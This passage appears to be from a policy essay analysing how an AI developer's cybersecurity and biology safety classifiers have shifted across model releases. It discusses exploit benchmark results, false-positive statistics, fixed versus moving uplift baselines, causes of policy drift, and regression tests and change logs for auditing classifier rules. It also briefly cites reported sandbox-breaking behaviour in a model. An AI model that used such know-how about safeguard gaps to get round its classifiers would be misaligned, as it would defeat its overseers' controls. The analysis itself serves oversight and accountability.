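The new test also makes predictable mistakes. Anyone, including an attacker, can download the source code of open-source software, so the classifier would let them search it for undiscovered flaws like Log4Shell, which was in an open-source logging program. But it would block a hospital from searching for flaws in a program it bought if the hospital has only the compiled version.

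Anthropic's own tests give some support for letting models search for flaws but blocking exploits. In one test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7 percent of attempts, compared with 79.4 percent for Opus 5 and 80.0 percent for Mythos 5. But it built the most serious kind of exploit for 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. In a separate test using known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced 245 working exploits in 250 attempts, while Opus 5 produced 131. In these tests, Mythos 5.1's advantage over Opus 5 was in exploiting flaws, not in finding them. However, the test of finding flaws counted any flaw that caused a particular kind of crash, so it is weak evidence about the rarest and most complex flaws.

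Anthropic also concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cybersecurity tasks relative to Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answers when the classifiers block a request. It based this on the classifiers firing consistently in all its tests of cybersecurity ability, but those tests all involved developing exploits. Fable 5.1 itself can now answer users who ask only for flaws in source code, so the conclusion doesn't clearly extend to those requests.

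The next model may have weakened the case for unrestricted searches. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. Those are the flaws that Anthropic said in July it wanted to keep Fable from finding. If Fable 5.2 is still allowed to search source code, general users may now be able to find some of them.

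That could still be the right policy, since defenders can use the same searches to fix their code. But Anthropic could no longer justify it by arguing that other models find the same flaws. It would have to show that defenders gain more than attackers even when the flaws are hard to find.

#### What the 60 percent figures measure

Reports describe the improvement in Fable 5.1 differently. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60 percent reduction in false positives. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

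These measures can differ a lot. If a hypothetical classifier blocks 1,000 requests and 800 are false positives, cutting false positives by 60 percent removes 480 blocks, or 48 percent of the total. Cutting all blocks by 60 percent removes 600, and the classifier might then let through some dangerous requests.

A change in the rules can also reduce blocks without making the classifier more accurate. Once Anthropic allows searches of source code, blocks on those searches should disappear even if the classifier is no better at recognizing anything else. Anthropic separately reported improvement on a sample of purely defensive work, where Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly less than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's. A language model labeled which sessions were defensive, so the result depends partly on the accuracy of those labels.

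In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, counting both correct and mistaken blocks. It also recorded 40 percent fewer biology blocks and 55 percent fewer blocks overall. If nearly all blocks fell into those two categories, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust, but readers can't confirm that from the drop in blocks.

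Combining the figures for the two releases would be a mistake, because two successive cuts of 60 percent would leave 16 percent of the original blocks only if both described the same measure on similar traffic. The starting point also matters, because Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 "at launch", before the July classifier added more false alarms.

### How the baseline moves

Uplift depends on what attackers can do without the model, so it can fall even if the model doesn't change. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, output that would have given an attacker a serious advantage in December 2021 gives none today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

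A rule against finding flaws "that other widely available models cannot find" covers less each time a competitor releases a better model, even if nobody edits the text. A rule against searching compiled programs still covers the same requests, but the reason for it may weaken as other tools catch up.

The baseline can be hard to measure. In June, Anthropic gave the tasks from Amazon's report to other models and found that they could do the same work. This is the right kind of test, but a rival model's ability counts toward the baseline only if an attacker can use it. A model that could find a flaw but reliably refuses to look for it is less useful to an attacker than one that anyone can download and run without safeguards.

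Anthropic has used both fixed and moving baselines. Its October 2024 policy required testers to show that attackers were highly unlikely to get help that greatly increased their abilities "relative to other available tools". The requirement gave no date for those tools. Anthropic's 2025 definition of the CBRN threshold compares full access to the model with the online resources of 2023. The imagined attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialist training. Anthropic chose a fixed date to measure how much risk the current generation of models creates, but admits that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

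A fixed baseline catches gradual increases that a moving one can miss. Suppose an attack requires 100 tasks, an attacker could complete 10 of them with 2023 tools, and each of five successive models adds another 8. By the fifth model, the attacker can complete 50. If a company strengthens its safeguards only when a model adds at least 10 tasks to what is already available, none of the five models will trigger stronger safeguards. If the company measures against the 2023 baseline instead, the second model will trigger them, because it brings the total to 26, which is 16 more than in 2023.

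However, a fixed baseline eventually leads companies to block help that people can easily get elsewhere. A fixed baseline is more useful for deciding whether AI models as a group have made attacks easier, while a moving one is better for deciding whether blocking a particular request would prevent anything. A company could reasonably use a fixed baseline for its capability tiers and a moving one for its classifier rules, as long as it made clear which it was using.

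A moving baseline also lets companies justify weaker safeguards by citing each other's. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the total risk from AI and to press the US government to act.

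### Telling justified revision from drift

A change in the rules is justified if the company can point to something relevant that has changed, such as the likely attacker, the route to harm, the model's abilities, the tools available elsewhere, or the evidence about the classifier's mistakes. Policy drift is a change in what the rules cover that no revised threat model explains. Drift can make the rules stricter or looser, and it may improve them, but it is a problem because nobody has checked whether it does.

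Several things could cause drift. The public record establishes that most of them are present, but it rarely shows what effect they have had.

| Possible cause | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited text | Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the biology safeguards it had used for Fable 5 | Some inherited rules no longer match the threat |
| Accumulated patches | The classifier Anthropic trained in June 2026 blocked more harmless coding requests | Several patches have together widened the boundary |
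| User complaints | Developers complained, and Anthropic says its classifiers may change in response to feedback | Complaints loosened the rules more than the evidence on risk justified |
| Commercial pressure | The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions | The fear of losing customers influenced the rules |
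| Relabeled tiers | Anthropic replaced its CBRN tiers with tiers for chemical and biological weapons | Classifier rules changed, or lost their stated purpose, as a result |

Inherited text is the hardest cause to notice because the wording stays the same. Reusing a rule is sensible if someone has checked that it still fits. Anthropic tested the underlying model's biology and chemistry abilities before releasing Fable 5.1, and said it kept the expanded safeguards because those abilities were so advanced. The same rules would need to be checked again for a model that had passed CB-2.

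When a developer revises its tiers, an existing classifier rule can lose the tier that supported it. Anthropic's earlier tiers included nuclear weapons, and the company built a nuclear classifier with the US government. Its current tiers cover only chemical and biological weapons, so the nuclear rules now need another justification, such as the company's usage policy. They may well have one, but readers can't find it in the tiers.

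Complaints and lost customers are weak evidence that a company has loosened its rules for the wrong reasons, because false positives are real mistakes and complaints are one of the best ways to find them. In June, Anthropic told Axios that it was being conservative at first and was working to improve the safeguards over time. The later reductions are consistent with that plan, but they are also consistent with a response to commercial pressure, so they are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

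The change to vulnerability searches is similar. Anthropic said that searching source code mainly helps defenders, but that was just as true in June, so it explains the content of the change better than its timing. Opus 5 already allowed these searches, which would have reduced the benefit of blocking them on Fable. Complaints from programmers may also have mattered. Anthropic did not record its reasons alongside the change, so outsiders have to guess.

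The classifier Anthropic trained in June is closer to drift, because its extra blocks on ordinary coding did not come from any new threat. Anthropic explained why it was blocking the reported technique, disclosed the extra blocks as a side effect, and promised to reduce them. This side effect is therefore much less worrying than a change nobody had noticed.

The effects of different causes can also cancel out in the total. If patches cause 100 new false alarms among security researchers while complaints lead to 100 fewer among web developers, the total stays the same, but the burden has shifted from a large, vocal group to a smaller one without anyone choosing this.

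### Records and tests that would expose drift

Anthropic's log for its scaling policy is a good model for a record of classifier rules. It lists nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026, with the date each took effect and, for five of them, a marked-up copy showing the changes. It also includes reasons for changes. For version 3.1, for example, Anthropic explained that readers had found its threshold for automated research ambiguous, because compressing two years of progress into one could mean either that AI abilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic confirmed that it meant the first.

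Anthropic keeps a similar record for some system cards. Two days after releasing Fable 5, it added a dated list of corrections to the model's card that includes even spelling changes.

The public record of the classifier rules is much harder to follow. Anthropic published its detailed cybersecurity categories in a July post and warned that the classifiers might change. The new rule on vulnerability searches appeared in September, in a system card of more than 200 pages for a different version of the model. Security researchers had to compare the two documents to find out what had changed.

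A proper record of a rule change would show the old and new wording side by side, with the reason, the date and the affected part of the threat model. It should also identify the classifier's version and cutoff, because changing either can affect what users experience even when the rule's wording stays the same. The company could show sensitive entries only to outside reviewers. Even a public entry that read "one rule narrowed because other tools now provide the same help" would let people see that a rule had changed and roughly why.

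Records show only the changes that a company knows it made. To find the others, the company can use regression tests, which software developers run after every update to check that it hasn't broken anything. For a classifier, the company would keep a fixed set of requests, run each new version on all of them, and examine every request where the decision changed.

In an invented example, the old version blocks 300 of 1,000 requests and the new one blocks 200. This one-third reduction could be the net result of allowing 140 requests that the old version blocked and blocking 40 that it allowed. If the recorded rule changes explain 110 of the newly allowed requests and none of the newly blocked ones, that leaves 70 unexplained changes to investigate, which the block totals alone would not show.

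Readers can then classify each unexplained request under both the old and new texts. If the classifications differ, the rewrite had an unrecorded effect. If they match, the retraining or the cutoff probably caused the change.

Anthropic has published comparisons of several versions of its safeguards, tested on the same two sets of vulnerability searches, one for source code and one for compiled programs. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the defensive searches than Fable 5. The safeguards on another model, Sonnet 5, missed some of the searches of compiled programs that they should have caught.

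Its broader test of harmful cybersecurity requests would be less useful for detecting drift. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every request in it, so it can't show whether the next version is stronger. If the requests are all easy, it might also miss a modest weakening. The fixed set therefore needs difficult requests near the boundary, including some that earlier versions got wrong.

If a company relabels all its test requests to match each rewritten rule, the new classifier will appear accurate even if the rule no longer fits the threat. Specialists should instead label each request by how much an answer would help the attacker in the threat model, and record the actor and baseline they assumed. The company can then see when an answer no longer gives the attacker extra help because other tools now provide it, or when a once-harmless answer has become important because the attacker in the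 threat model is now an expert.

Fixed sets also become outdated, and developers may end up training on them. A company could keep part of the set unchanged for comparison, replace the rest regularly, and let an outside group keep some of the requests secret. The set should include ordinary professional work from every field near the boundary, particularly fields with few users, because a classifier could block most of a small field's work without changing the company's overall figures much.
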